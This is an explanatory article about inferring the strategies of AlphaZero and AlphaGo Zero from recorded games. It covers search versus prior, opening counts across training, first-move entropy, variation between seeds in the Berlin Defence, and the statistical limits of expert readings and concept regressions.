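# Discovering strategies from the behaviour of trained game-playing agents

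## What rollouts are and what can be read from them

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses actions in a game. Many of the strongest agents learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions, receive a signal of success or failure, such as a win or a loss, and shift towards the actions that led to success. No programmer tells such an agent how to open a chess game or when to bluff at poker. People who want to know its strategies therefore study its play, as chess professionals study a future opponent's games. They count how often it plays each opening, read its games move by move and look for moves that no human would have made.

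Methods for discovering an agent's strategies start from rollouts, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions from the agent's play. The written score of a chess game is a rollout, and so is a log of every screen and button press in one attempt at a video-game level. A rollout shows what the agent did once. To infer from it what the agent generally does, an observer has to know something about how the agent picks its moves.

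### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero is a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. It began with random moves and played 44 million games in about nine hours. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that it later played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, winning 155 and losing six.

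The agent is built around a neural network that takes a position as input and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, called the prior. The other is the value estimate, a number between −1 and +1 for the expected result, where a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A value of 0.2 could mean 20% wins and 80% draws, or 60% wins and 40% losses, so the value alone does not distinguish a small, safe advantage from a game that either side could win.

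Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations rather than simply playing the move with the highest prior. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, with 800 simulations per move in training. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and steps forward through moves, favouring those with a high prior, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the averages of all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program compares how often it visited each candidate move, and in match play it chooses the most visited one.

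Training then pulls the network towards what the search found. Write z for the result of the game, v for the value estimate, p(a) for the prior of move a and q(a) for the share of search visits that move a received. The program adjusts the network to make this quantity small, along with a penalty on large weights:

(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a)

The squared term pushes the value estimate towards actual results. The sum pushes the prior towards the visit shares.

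So the move the agent plays can differ from the one its prior favours. Suppose the prior gives 60% to a quiet developing move and 10% to a bishop sacrifice. The search looks at the quiet move first. But if simulations that pass through the sacrifice keep returning higher values, later simulations go there too. After 800 simulations the sacrifice may have the most visits, in which case the agent plays it. An observer who read only the prior would have concluded that the agent prefers quiet play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied the network without its search. They caution that their data have the same limitation, because the prior does not always pick the move that AlphaZero plays with search switched on.

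How AlphaZero plays also depends on the checkpoint and the seed. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved at a given point in training, and early checkpoints play quite differently from late ones. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, and runs of the same method with different seeds can produce agents with different habits. Across four runs, McGrath and colleagues found two different favourite replies to the same opening.

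### Reading a chess score

Chess players name each square by a letter, a to h from White's left, and a number, 1 to 8 from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a move without a piece letter is a pawn move. "1. e4" means that White's first move is a pawn to e4, and "1... e5" means that Black replies by moving a pawn to e5. An x marks a capture, and O-O marks castling, which moves the king and a rook together and usually brings the king to safety. One turn by one player is a ply, so ten moves in the usual numbering are twenty plies. The opening is the first phase of the game, and players have named and analysed thousands of opening sequences.

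Playing strength is measured on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

### The probability of a rollout

An agent's policy, usually written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. For AlphaZero, "policy" can mean the prior alone or the whole procedure with search, so a study has to make clear which one it measured.

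The policy alone does not determine the rollout, because the game answers back. Let s₁ be the first situation in which the agent must act, a₁ its action, s₂ the next situation in which it must act, and so on. Then

P(rollout) = π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × P(s₃|s₂, a₂) × …

The π terms are the agent's choices. The P terms are the game's responses, which include dice, cards and whatever the opponent does.

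Take an agent that plays White and chooses moves at random according to AlphaZero's prior. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues put the prior for 1. d4 at 38%. Suppose, with invented numbers from here on, that Black replies 1... Nf6 half the time and that White then plays 2. c4 with probability 0.6. The chance of seeing 1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 is

0.38 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.114

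or about one game in nine. Now let the agent meet an opponent who plays 1... Nf6 only one time in ten. The chance falls to 0.38 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.023, about one game in 44. White's policy has not changed at all, yet the same rollout has become five times rarer. In self-play the middle factor comes from the agent's policy as well, which means that a collection of self-play games shows how the agent behaves against one very particular opponent.

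Chess has no randomness of its own, because each move determines the next position, so Tomašev and colleagues could compute the probability of an opening sequence under the prior by multiplying its move probabilities. They estimated that the prior's spread over the first twenty plies of ordinary chess is equivalent to about 2.6 trillion equally likely sequences. Any exact game of some length is therefore rare when moves come from the prior. Observers usually count a feature of the games for this reason, such as the first move or an early exchange of queens, rather than how often a whole game occurs.

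### Why an agent can play the same game twice

When search is switched on and the agent always chooses the most visited move, however, the same position, network and search budget lead to almost the same visit counts, so the agent makes the same move. In self-play both sides do this, so a thousand recorded games could be nearly identical. When Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero always play its best move from fixed openings, results still differed between games because parallel parts of the search finished in a different order each time.

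Researchers who want variety have to add it, usually by sampling. Suppose 800 simulations visited three moves 600, 150 and 50 times. An agent that plays the most visited move will choose the first one every time. An agent that samples in proportion to visits will choose it 75% of the time, the second about 19% and the third about 6%. Silver and colleagues sampled in proportion to visits during training and played the most visited move in matches. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer, earlier version of the chess-knowledge study, describes training games with sampled moves for the first thirty plies and random noise mixed into the prior. Tomašev's group also sampled the early moves of the games it used for its general statistics.

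Sampled games include moves that the agent would not play at its best, and some of the later play responds to those moves. Counts of openings in these games therefore depend on both the agent and the sampling rule.

### Older meanings of "rollout"

The word "rollout" has two earlier uses, both still found in the literature on game-playing agents. Backgammon players roll out a position by playing it to the end many times with fresh dice and averaging the results, which estimates how good the position is without anyone needing to look at the individual games. In tree search, a rollout is either one of the simulations inside the search or a path through the tree that the search builds. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for such a path, meaning a sequence of moves that AlphaZero considers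 and the positions they would lead to. Much of that path may never be played. In what follows, "rollout" means only a recorded game, which contains just the moves that the agent actually made.

### Strategies and biases

A strategy is a pattern of actions across many situations that serves an outcome. One example in chess is castling before launching an attack. The player uses a move or two to protect the king so that a counterattack will do less harm. Human players already use and teach this strategy.

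An action bias is a tendency to favour an action whether or not the situation calls for it. Tomašev and colleagues found what looks like one when they trained AlphaZero on a version of chess in which stalemate counts as a win. Stalemate, normally a draw, means that the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. Of the games that one side won, 37.2% ended in stalemate, but AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could also have given checkmate. Both scored as a full win, so training did not favour either. Someone who saw only the percentage would conclude that stalemate had become a major way to win, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that the figure is inflated.

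An unfamiliar strategy is one that is absent from, or rejected in, the human record of the game. Schut and colleagues give a probable example. White is attacking a weakened king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, a slow plan that relaxes the pressure on the king. Whether a strategy is unfamiliar depends on the record used for comparison. Here the researchers used a sample of grandmaster games, which they compared with AlphaZero's games using the network's internal activity.

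### Three inferences

People who report a strategy from observed play have usually inferred a pattern from the rollouts, a reason for the pattern, and, from that reason, how the agent would play in situations nobody has observed. Any one of these inferences can be wrong even if the other two are right.

Inferring a pattern from rollouts partly takes ordinary statistics. If an agent opens 380 of 1,000 independent games with 1. d4, the estimated rate is 38%, with a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points. But a nearly deterministic agent's games are not independent, so a thousand of them may be only as informative as a few dozen independent games. The margin also applies only to the checkpoint, sampling rule and amount of search used in those games. McGrath and colleagues caution against reading too much into their agent's clear preference for 1. d4, because it was trained on quick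 games with extra randomness.

The reason behind a pattern is harder to establish, since the same moves fit many explanations. Schut and colleagues sort explanations for a chosen line of play into three kinds: it may increase something useful, such as the activity of the pieces; it may avoid something harmful, such as the loss of a piece; or it may be arbitrary, because another line was about as good. They used search statistics to filter out the arbitrary cases, dropping pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts. An observer who has only the record of the moves cannot do this, and may mistake an arbitrary choice for a purposeful one.

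A reason for an agent's behaviour is useful when it predicts what the agent will do in another position or against another opponent, what a second training run will produce, or whether a human player who copies the idea will benefit. One way to check such a prediction is an altered-game test, which changes one feature of the game to see whether the behaviour changes. For example, if an agent plays an opening because it allows early castling, it should play that opening less often in a game without castling.

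One case in the longer version of McGrath and colleagues' paper involves all three inferences. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, watched self-play games from successive stages of training and noticed that tactical skill (handling short forcing sequences) seemed to develop before positional skill (slowly improving one's position). The researchers proposed that this happens because the prior is spread almost evenly over all moves early in training, which makes the search wide and shallow. A shallow search is enough for short tactics, but positional play needs a deeper one, which becomes possible only once the prior assigns little probability to bad moves.

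They then looked at games that Kramnik had not seen. He picked ten tactical and ten positional openings, and checkpoints from 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps played 1,000 games per set in each pairing. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the agent gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. These differences are consistent with Kramnik's remark, but the researchers call them marginal, and draws may explain them. The positional openings produced many more draws (58.4% against 33.8% in the later pairing), and draws bring two players' scores closer together whatever either has learned. If positional skill came later, we would also expect the positional gain to overtake the tactical gain at some stage, but it had not done so by 128,000 steps. The proposed reason was not tested either, because all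 the games ran at about one second per move and nobody checked whether positional skill varied with search depth.

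## Opening choices counted over the course of training

Openings are the easiest part of an agent's play to count. Every game of chess starts from the same position, the common sequences have long had names, and collections of human games go back five centuries. Counting openings at successive checkpoints shows which ones the agent adopts, in what order, and which it later drops. It is harder to know whether a second training run would produce the same preferences.

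### Twelve human openings in AlphaZero's training games

In 2017, Silver and colleagues took the twelve openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database, and plotted each opening's share of AlphaZero's self-play games against training time. AlphaZero arrived at all twelve without seeing a human game, and it played each one frequently during training.

The chess blogger Alberto Chueca describes the French Defence (1. e4 e6) as an early favourite of AlphaZero that fell to almost zero after about two hours of training, and he reports a similar fall for the Caro-Kann Defence (1. e4 c6). The fall in the French shows only that it became rare in games between copies of the same agent. Chueca concludes that AlphaZero refuted it, but a refutation would be a line of play that leaves Black clearly worse whatever Black does, and a falling frequency does not provide one.

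An opening such as the French Defence could become rare without any change in how Black plays. The French requires White to play 1. e4 and Black to answer 1... e6, so its frequency is the product of two probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that White opens 1. e4 in 60% of games and Black answers 1... e6 in 30% of those. The French then appears in 18% of all games. If White comes to prefer 1. d4 and plays 1. e4 in only 10% of games, the French drops to 3%, although Black still answers 1. e4 with 1... e6 30% of the time.

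The count also depends on how one defines an opening. Silver and colleagues printed ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. In two of them, AlphaZero opened 1. d4, Stockfish replied 1... e6, and the game had become a French Defence by Black's third move. Both games would count as queen's pawn openings if classified by first moves, but as French Defences if classified by the position reached.

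A more basic limit is that the count covered only twelve openings, all favourites of human players, so it could show AlphaZero rediscovering human openings but not inventing new ones.

Silver and colleagues also played a 100-game match against Stockfish from each of the twelve openings. AlphaZero won all the matches convincingly, and they took this as a sign that it had mastered a wide range of positions. Ranking the openings by these results would be a mistake. In *The AI of Google Learns Chess and Defeats Stockfish*, the grandmaster Miguel Illescas (2018) pointed out that Stockfish had to play the main match without its opening book, a stored collection of recommended moves. He gives an example from the Queen's Indian Defence, where White offers a pawn with 7. d5. Any opening book, he writes, gives 11... d5, which frees Black's position. In two of the ten printed games, Stockfish instead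 played 11... Bf6 and allowed a White knight to settle on d6.

Stockfish's lack of an opening book does not explain AlphaZero's success, since DeepMind (2018) later reported that AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. In a third printed game, Stockfish did play 11... d5 and still lost. But a match score depends on how both programs play after the opening as well as on the opening itself, and AlphaZero was the stronger player throughout.

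### Joseki in AlphaGo Zero's training games

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go by self-play alone. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Play usually begins in the corners, where professionals have worked out standard sequences called joseki. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017, *Nature*) follows these sequences through a training run of about three days and 4.9 million games.

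As in chess, the researchers started with a list of human openings, here five joseki common in professional play, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. They noted when each first occurred in self-play, counting rotated and mirrored versions as the same sequence. All five appeared. Luck does not explain this, because the chance that a game of random moves opens with one particular six-move sequence, in any of its eight orientations, is about one in 265 trillion.

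The first occurrence of a sequence is still weak evidence that the agent prefers it. AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, sampled early moves with added noise in its training games, so a sequence could appear once even if the agent would hardly ever choose it when playing at its best. The five joseki also stayed rare, as the frequency scales on their plots end at values between 0.0025% and 0.4%.

The researchers then set aside the human list and looked for corner sequences that had been the most common in at least one iteration of self-play, where each iteration was 25,000 games. At 10 hours, the most common was a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play. In this invasion, a player places a stone on the third line from both edges, inside a corner that the opponent has already claimed. Later in the run, AlphaGo Zero switched to a variation that was new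 to human players.

This way of counting can detect an unfamiliar strategy, which the twelve-opening count in chess could not. But the favourites changed several times in three days, so any claim about AlphaGo Zero's favourite joseki should specify the point in training. The favourite's lead could also be slight, since the frequency scales for even these sequences ended at 3.5% or lower. The team also trained a larger network from scratch for 40 days but gave the joseki timeline only for the shorter run, so it is unclear whether another run would go through the same favourites or end with the same new variation.

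AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners learn about ladders almost at once. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones while the other keeps extending it, sometimes right across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, after many ideas that human teachers treat as more advanced.

The team also trained a second network to imitate human games. On a set of professional games, this network's top choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the network that had learned by self-play. These figures give a rough idea of how far the self-taught network's choices differed from those of professionals. The self-taught player still defeated the imitator within the first 24 hours of training. Overall, the counts support the claim that one run reproduced some well-known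 human sequences, agreed with professionals about half the time and finished with at least one preference of its own. This is narrower than the claim in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that it accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

### When standard openings appear

For chess, McGrath and colleagues read AlphaZero's prior in chosen positions at successive checkpoints instead of counting games. This avoids the problem with the French Defence, because the prior after 1. e4 gives the probability of each reply by Black, however often White plays 1. e4. It also removes sampling error, since the network outputs these probabilities directly. However, the results describe the agent before any search.

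Training lasted 1,000,000 steps, each of which adjusted the network on a batch of 4,096 positions. For the first 25,000 steps the prior was roughly uniform, so 1. e4 was about as likely as 1. f3, which weakens White's king and gains nothing in return. AlphaZero adopted most of the standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, a period covering 3.5% of the run.

The move 1. e4 went from one of twenty options to an established choice within about 10,000 steps. Before training, the four most respectable replies to it (1... c5, 1... c6, 1... e5 and 1... e6) had a combined probability of 20%, as any four of Black's twenty moves would. By the end of this period they had 80%. After 1. e4 e5, the network soon gave weight to both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly. Its preferences shifted more slowly over the remaining hundreds of thousands of steps.

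McGrath and colleagues connect the timing of this change, at 25,000 steps, with the value of the pieces, which the network learned mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. The benefit of a good opening is small and comes late. A player who develops pieces quickly may win a pawn fifteen moves later, which helps only if the player can tell that an extra pawn is worth having. Until the network has learned this, the choice of first move makes little difference to the result, so training has little to reinforce. The order of events fits this account, but the researchers did not test it, for example by giving a network the piece values in advance.

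McGrath and colleagues considered whether the delay might be an artefact of the training set-up. Training began with a store of 1,000,000 positions from random games, and a network that keeps learning from random games will not learn openings. But at 4,096 positions per step, the program gets through such a store in fewer than 250 steps. The networks that generated the games were also replaced every 1,000 steps, or 25 times by step 25,000. The leftover random games therefore cannot explain the delay. They say, however, that the onset would shift if the networks were replaced more or less often. They used the settings that had produced the strongest agent and did not study settings that produced much weaker ones, so the figure of 25,000 steps is specific to this configuration. Networks trained with other settings may well also learn piece values before openings, but that needs testing too.

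### Entropy of the first move

To compare AlphaZero with human players, McGrath and colleagues measured how widely each spreads its first moves. The measure is entropy. If the possible first moves have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A player who always opens with the same move has an entropy of 0. White has 20 legal first moves, and if all are equally likely the entropy is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, the maximum. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of moves, which is the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy. A player who opens 1. e4 half the time and 1. d4 and 1. c4 a quarter of the time each has an entropy of 1.5 bits, or 2.8 effective moves, slightly under three because the choices are uneven.

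The human games came from a large commercial database. The earliest was played in Valencia in 1475. The researchers used all 135 games available from before 1800, 1,175 from 1800 to 1850, 9,615 from 1850 to 1900, and roughly 10,000 per decade after that. The table gives the entropies that McGrath and colleagues report, along with the effective number of moves calculated from each.

| First-move choices | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of moves |
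|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after 1,000,000 steps, first run | 2.76 | 6.8 |
| AlphaZero after 1,000,000 steps, second run | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| AlphaZero after 1,000,000 steps, third run | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

Human players started with 1. e4 and branched out over time. Andrei Kapishnikov, one of the paper's lead authors, told the chess publisher ChessBase that "the picture is flipped" with AlphaZero, which started with all the opening moves and narrowed them down during training.

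### How good is the comparison with human history?

The two measurements move in opposite directions in large part because they start at different points. A network with random weights spreads its prior about evenly, so its entropy starts at the maximum and can only fall, while the human figure starts close to zero and has little room to fall. AlphaZero's record also includes a beginner phase that the human record lacks. The players of 1475 already knew the game, and nobody wrote down the earlier games in which people found out that some first moves are better than others. A fairer comparison would start at around 60,000 steps, once the agent had adopted the standard openings, and measure whether its choices widened or narrowed from there.

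The AlphaZero and human figures are also hard to compare because each AlphaZero figure describes one network, whereas the human figures describe many players. If one player always opens 1. e4 and another always opens 1. d4, each has an entropy of 0, but an equal number of games from each has a combined entropy of 1 bit. Human first moves could therefore have become more varied over the centuries even if no individual player's did, because more people with different tastes entered the record. Measuring individual players over their careers, or pooling many AlphaZero runs, would settle this.

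Only 135 games date from before 1800, about one every two and a half years from 1475 on. If only two first moves occurred among them, an entropy of 0.33 bits would mean about 127 games with one move and eight with the other. Small samples make entropy estimates too low, but with 135 games and 20 possible moves the expected shortfall is at most about 0.1 bits, so sample size alone cannot explain the rise of 1.54 bits to the late twentieth century. Which games survived matters more. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that much of early chess went unrecorded and that the quality of the games varies by period. They also selected games differently by date, sampling at random from games of at least 20 moves for the years before 1970 and taking games by the highest-rated players for the years after.

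AlphaZero's training noise inflates the entropy. Noise made up a quarter of the prior that the search used in training games, and the network learns from those searches, so its own prior keeps some weight on every first move. If an agent regarded four first moves as equally good and the other sixteen as worthless, its true effective number of moves would be 4. If a quarter of the probability were then spread evenly over all twenty moves, each good move would have 20% and each bad one 1.25%, giving an entropy of 3.12 bits, or 8.7 effective moves. The real effect should be smaller, because the search gives bad moves fewer visits than the noise alone would give them. Yet even if only 10% of the probability were spread evenly, the effective number would be 5.9.

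The finished AlphaZero networks have 7 or 8 effective moves, against 3.7 for modern grandmasters. Noise could account for much of this gap, so the networks may not be more varied than the grandmasters.

Human players relied on 1. e4 for centuries, and 1. d4 became as popular only in the early twentieth century, whereas AlphaZero took up both moves at about the same time. This supports the modest conclusion, which does not depend on entropy, that not every learner of chess has to go through a long reliance on 1. e4. McGrath and colleagues call their view of the two histories narrow because it leaves out middlegames and endgames.

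### Four runs and one opening

The clearest result about other training runs comes from the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings in chess (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5). White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black's traditional reply is 3... a6, which forces White to decide at once whether to take the knight or retreat the bishop. In the Berlin Defence, 3... Nf6, Black leaves the bishop alone and attacks White's pawn on e4. Theorists long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black, but it became fashionable after Vladimir Kramnik championed it at the highest level.

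AlphaZero played Black in two of the ten games that Silver and colleagues printed in 2017, and both were Berlin Defences. McGrath and colleagues also show a training run in which AlphaZero came to favour the Berlin soon after learning the basics of the game, whereas human players took centuries to appreciate it. Someone might conclude from these two games and one run that AlphaZero agreed with Kramnik about the opening and had quickly found what people had missed.

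However, McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different seeds and read the prior for Black's third move after 1,000,000 steps in each run:

| Training run | 3... Nf6 (Berlin Defence) | 3... a6 | 3... Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

In two runs AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin Defence, and in two others it strongly prefers 3... a6. The runs used the same training method, settings and rules of chess, and differed only in their random choices. The claim that AlphaZero prefers the Berlin Defence is therefore true of only some AlphaZero networks.

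Ten million games sampled from this position in the second run would have shown that run's preference for the Berlin very precisely, but given no information about the first run. For a claim about AlphaZero as a method, the sample size is the number of training runs, which here is four. Two of the four settled on the Berlin, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that would do so is about 7% to 93%.

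The split probably arises because the prior guides the search and training then pulls the prior towards the search's choices. The values returned by the search correct a bad start when one reply is clearly better, but when two replies are about equally good, a small early lead can grow until one has nearly all the probability. McGrath and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they do say that there is no major difference between the two replies in chess theory and that they are not surprised to find them partly interchangeable. If this explanation is right, we can infer little from a preference of 92.8% about how much more highly the agent evaluates the Berlin. The preference may reflect an almost arbitrary choice that training has reinforced.

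One preference in the same table did hold across runs. In all four, 3... Nf6 and 3... a6 together receive between 93% and 95% of the probability, and 3... Bc5 never receives more than 1.3%. The table is therefore evidence that AlphaZero usually answers the Ruy Lopez with one of those two moves and rarely with 3... Bc5, but it doesn't establish which of the two AlphaZero prefers.

These numbers also show that a population can vary its openings more than its individual members do. If all the replies outside the table count as one further move, the average entropy within a run is 0.63 bits, or about 1.6 effective moves. Averaging the four priors first, as if the networks were four players in a database, raises the entropy to 1.30 bits, or about 2.5 effective moves. The human figures could have grown in the same way, through players specialising in different openings, without any one player becoming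 more flexible.

McGrath and colleagues apply their caveat about training settings to all these findings. Four seeds under one configuration cannot show how a different amount of noise or search would affect the split. Leela Chess Zero, another neural-network chess engine, would be a natural choice for repeating the count because it would vary the program as well as the seed. However, estimating the proportion precisely would require many runs. If twenty runs split ten to ten, the 95% confidence interval for the Berlin's share would still run from 27% to 73%.

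## Expert readings of AlphaZero's chess games

Researchers have to decide in advance what to count. A strong player who reads whole games can also notice things nobody thought to list, such as a habit of attacking too early. However, a reading is harder to check than a count. Vladimir Kramnik read games between AlphaZero checkpoints to find out what the agent learned at each stage of training. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, read the games of the fully trained agent to describe its style.

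### What Kramnik saw at each stage

McGrath and colleagues took checkpoints from a single training run at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps and had each one play the next. Kramnik received a random sample of 100 games from each of the three pairings. He gave his assessment before seeing the team's quantitative results.

In the earliest pairing, he saw that the two checkpoints handled material, the pieces and pawns each side has left, differently. The 16,000-step checkpoint valued the pieces only crudely. It misjudged complicated positions and entered exchanges that lost material. The 32,000-step checkpoint valued the pieces soundly and won all 100 games.

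The checkpoints at 32,000 and 64,000 steps differed mainly in how they handled king safety in positions where the two sides had different kinds of advantage. The earlier checkpoint underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. Against the later checkpoint, it won one game, drew 20 and lost 79. Kramnik added that the later checkpoint seemed somewhat stronger in every respect.

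Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the agent became much better at judging which attacks would succeed. The later checkpoint sometimes accepted material sacrificed for an attack, defended well, and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference in positional play and endgames. The journal article reports 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the later checkpoint. These add up to only 80 games, so the published figures must contain a mistake.

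These descriptions are specific enough for someone else to check. However, Kramnik was the study's only reader and one of its authors, and he knew from the results which side had played better. When one side wins all 100 games, the loser's mistakes are bound to stand out. In a stricter test, a second grandmaster would use Kramnik's descriptions to tell the checkpoints apart without seeing the results. If the second reader could do it, the themes would be specific to the checkpoints and not just typical of lost games in general.

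### Predicting the value estimate from chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues also used a method that did not involve reading games to estimate when the network acquired the same knowledge. They examined how well familiar chess concepts predict the network's value estimate, and how this changes over training.

The method is a regression. For each position, the researchers calculate scores c₁, c₂ and so on for a list of concepts. They then look for weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b, that bring

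tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

as close as possible to the value estimate. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, which is the range of the value estimate. The team fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on another 30,000, and repeated this for successive checkpoints.

In the simplest version, the concepts are the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and a knight 0.6. A knight is then worth three pawns, and a side that is a knight up and a pawn down has a predicted value of tanh(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.38. Chess books usually give a knight or bishop three points, a rook five and a queen nine. The fitted weights were close to these values by about 128,000 steps.

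A second version used six scores from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The king safety score, for example, depends on which pieces attack the squares around the king and how well its pawns shelter it. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable.

In the longer version of McGrath and colleagues' paper, material begins to predict the value estimate at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility begin to do so at 32,000. Space comes late and has a low weight. In the journal version, which repeats the analysis over three seeds, some of these effects appear much earlier. The weights for material and space differ significantly from zero at 2,000 steps, and those for king safety, threats and mobility do so after 8,000, although these three grow substantially only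 from 32,000. When a concept "appears" therefore depends on whether one means that its weight is detectable or that it is large.

The order of learning in the regression broadly agrees with Kramnik's. The network learned the value of the pieces mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and he saw the difference in material between 16,000 and 32,000. The weight on king safety grew from 32,000 steps, where his king-safety theme begins. But the weights on mobility and threats grew over the same period, and he did not single them out. His last finding, about judging which attacks will succeed, has no counterpart in the regression. A large weight on king safety means that the value estimate varies strongly with the king safety score, but an agent with such a weight could still misjudge attacks.

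The agreement is also less surprising than it looks, because human beginners learn what the pieces are worth before they learn much about protecting the king. Kramnik had not seen the regression, but he knew how people improve at chess and might have expected material to come first. The agreement on timing is better evidence than the agreement on order, since he could not have known from human pupils at which training step the agent would stop losing material.

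A regression of this kind shows only correlation, so the network may not use any of the concepts. For example, if a network responded only to the number of enemy pieces near its king, Stockfish's king safety score would still receive a weight because it partly reflects that number, even though the network ignored the pawn shelter. McGrath and colleagues also trained simple models, called probes, to predict concepts from the network's internal activity, and they acknowledge the same difficulty. A probe cannot distinguish a concept from something correlated with it.

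To show that the network uses a concept, one would have to change the concept and see whether the value estimate changes. This is difficult in chess because changing one concept can also change another. The researchers give the example of a queen that is under attack and also shields its own king from check. Moving the queen to safety would expose the king. One could instead alter the network's internal activity directly, but this may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, and its output may then be uninformative.

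### Does tactical skill come before positional skill?

McGrath and colleagues tested Kramnik's remark that tactical skill seemed to come first by comparing checkpoints in two sets of openings. His ten tactical openings included the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian Defence, and his ten positional ones included the Berlin Defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined. He chose lines that theory considers equal for both sides, and each checkpoint played both White and Black. The researchers give these results for the later checkpoint in each pairing, to which the last column adds the ratio of wins to losses:

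| Pairing and openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000 steps, tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 | 20 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 steps, positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 | 64 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 steps, tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 | 4.3 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 steps, positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 | 9.9 |

The Elo gains follow from the other figures. In the top row, the average score per game is 0.823 + 0.136/2 = 0.891. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating difference d for an average score s:

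d = 400 log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) = 400 log₁₀(0.891 / 0.109) = 365

The same calculation gives 341 for the second row instead of the published 343, which makes no difference to what follows.

The gains in the tactical openings exceed those in the positional ones by 22 points and then by 29. To see whether chance could produce such gaps, we need their standard errors. Each game scores 1, ½ or 0, so the variance of one game in the top row is

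0.823 × 1 + 0.136 × ¼ − 0.891² = 0.063

Over 1,000 independent games, the standard error of the average score is √(0.063/1,000) = 0.0079. At this score, a change of 0.01 corresponds to about 18 Elo points, so the gain of 365 has a standard error of about 14 points. The gain for the positional openings has a standard error of about 12 points, so the standard error of the gap between the two gains is √(14² + 12²), or about 18 points. A gap of 22 points is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily arise by chance.

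In the later pairing, the standard error of the gap is about 12 points, so the 29-point gap is 2.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 1% of the time. If all the games were independent, this would be reasonable evidence of a real difference.

The games are not independent, because each set consists of 100 games from each of ten lines. If one line suits the later checkpoint, all 100 of its games tend to go the same way. If the results of two games from the same line have correlation ρ, the variance increases by a factor of 1 + 99ρ. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the standard error would rise from about 12 to about 16 points, and the gap would fall to 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two. If ρ were 0.05, the standard error would be 28 points. The published totals combine all ten lines, so they don't show how large ρ is.

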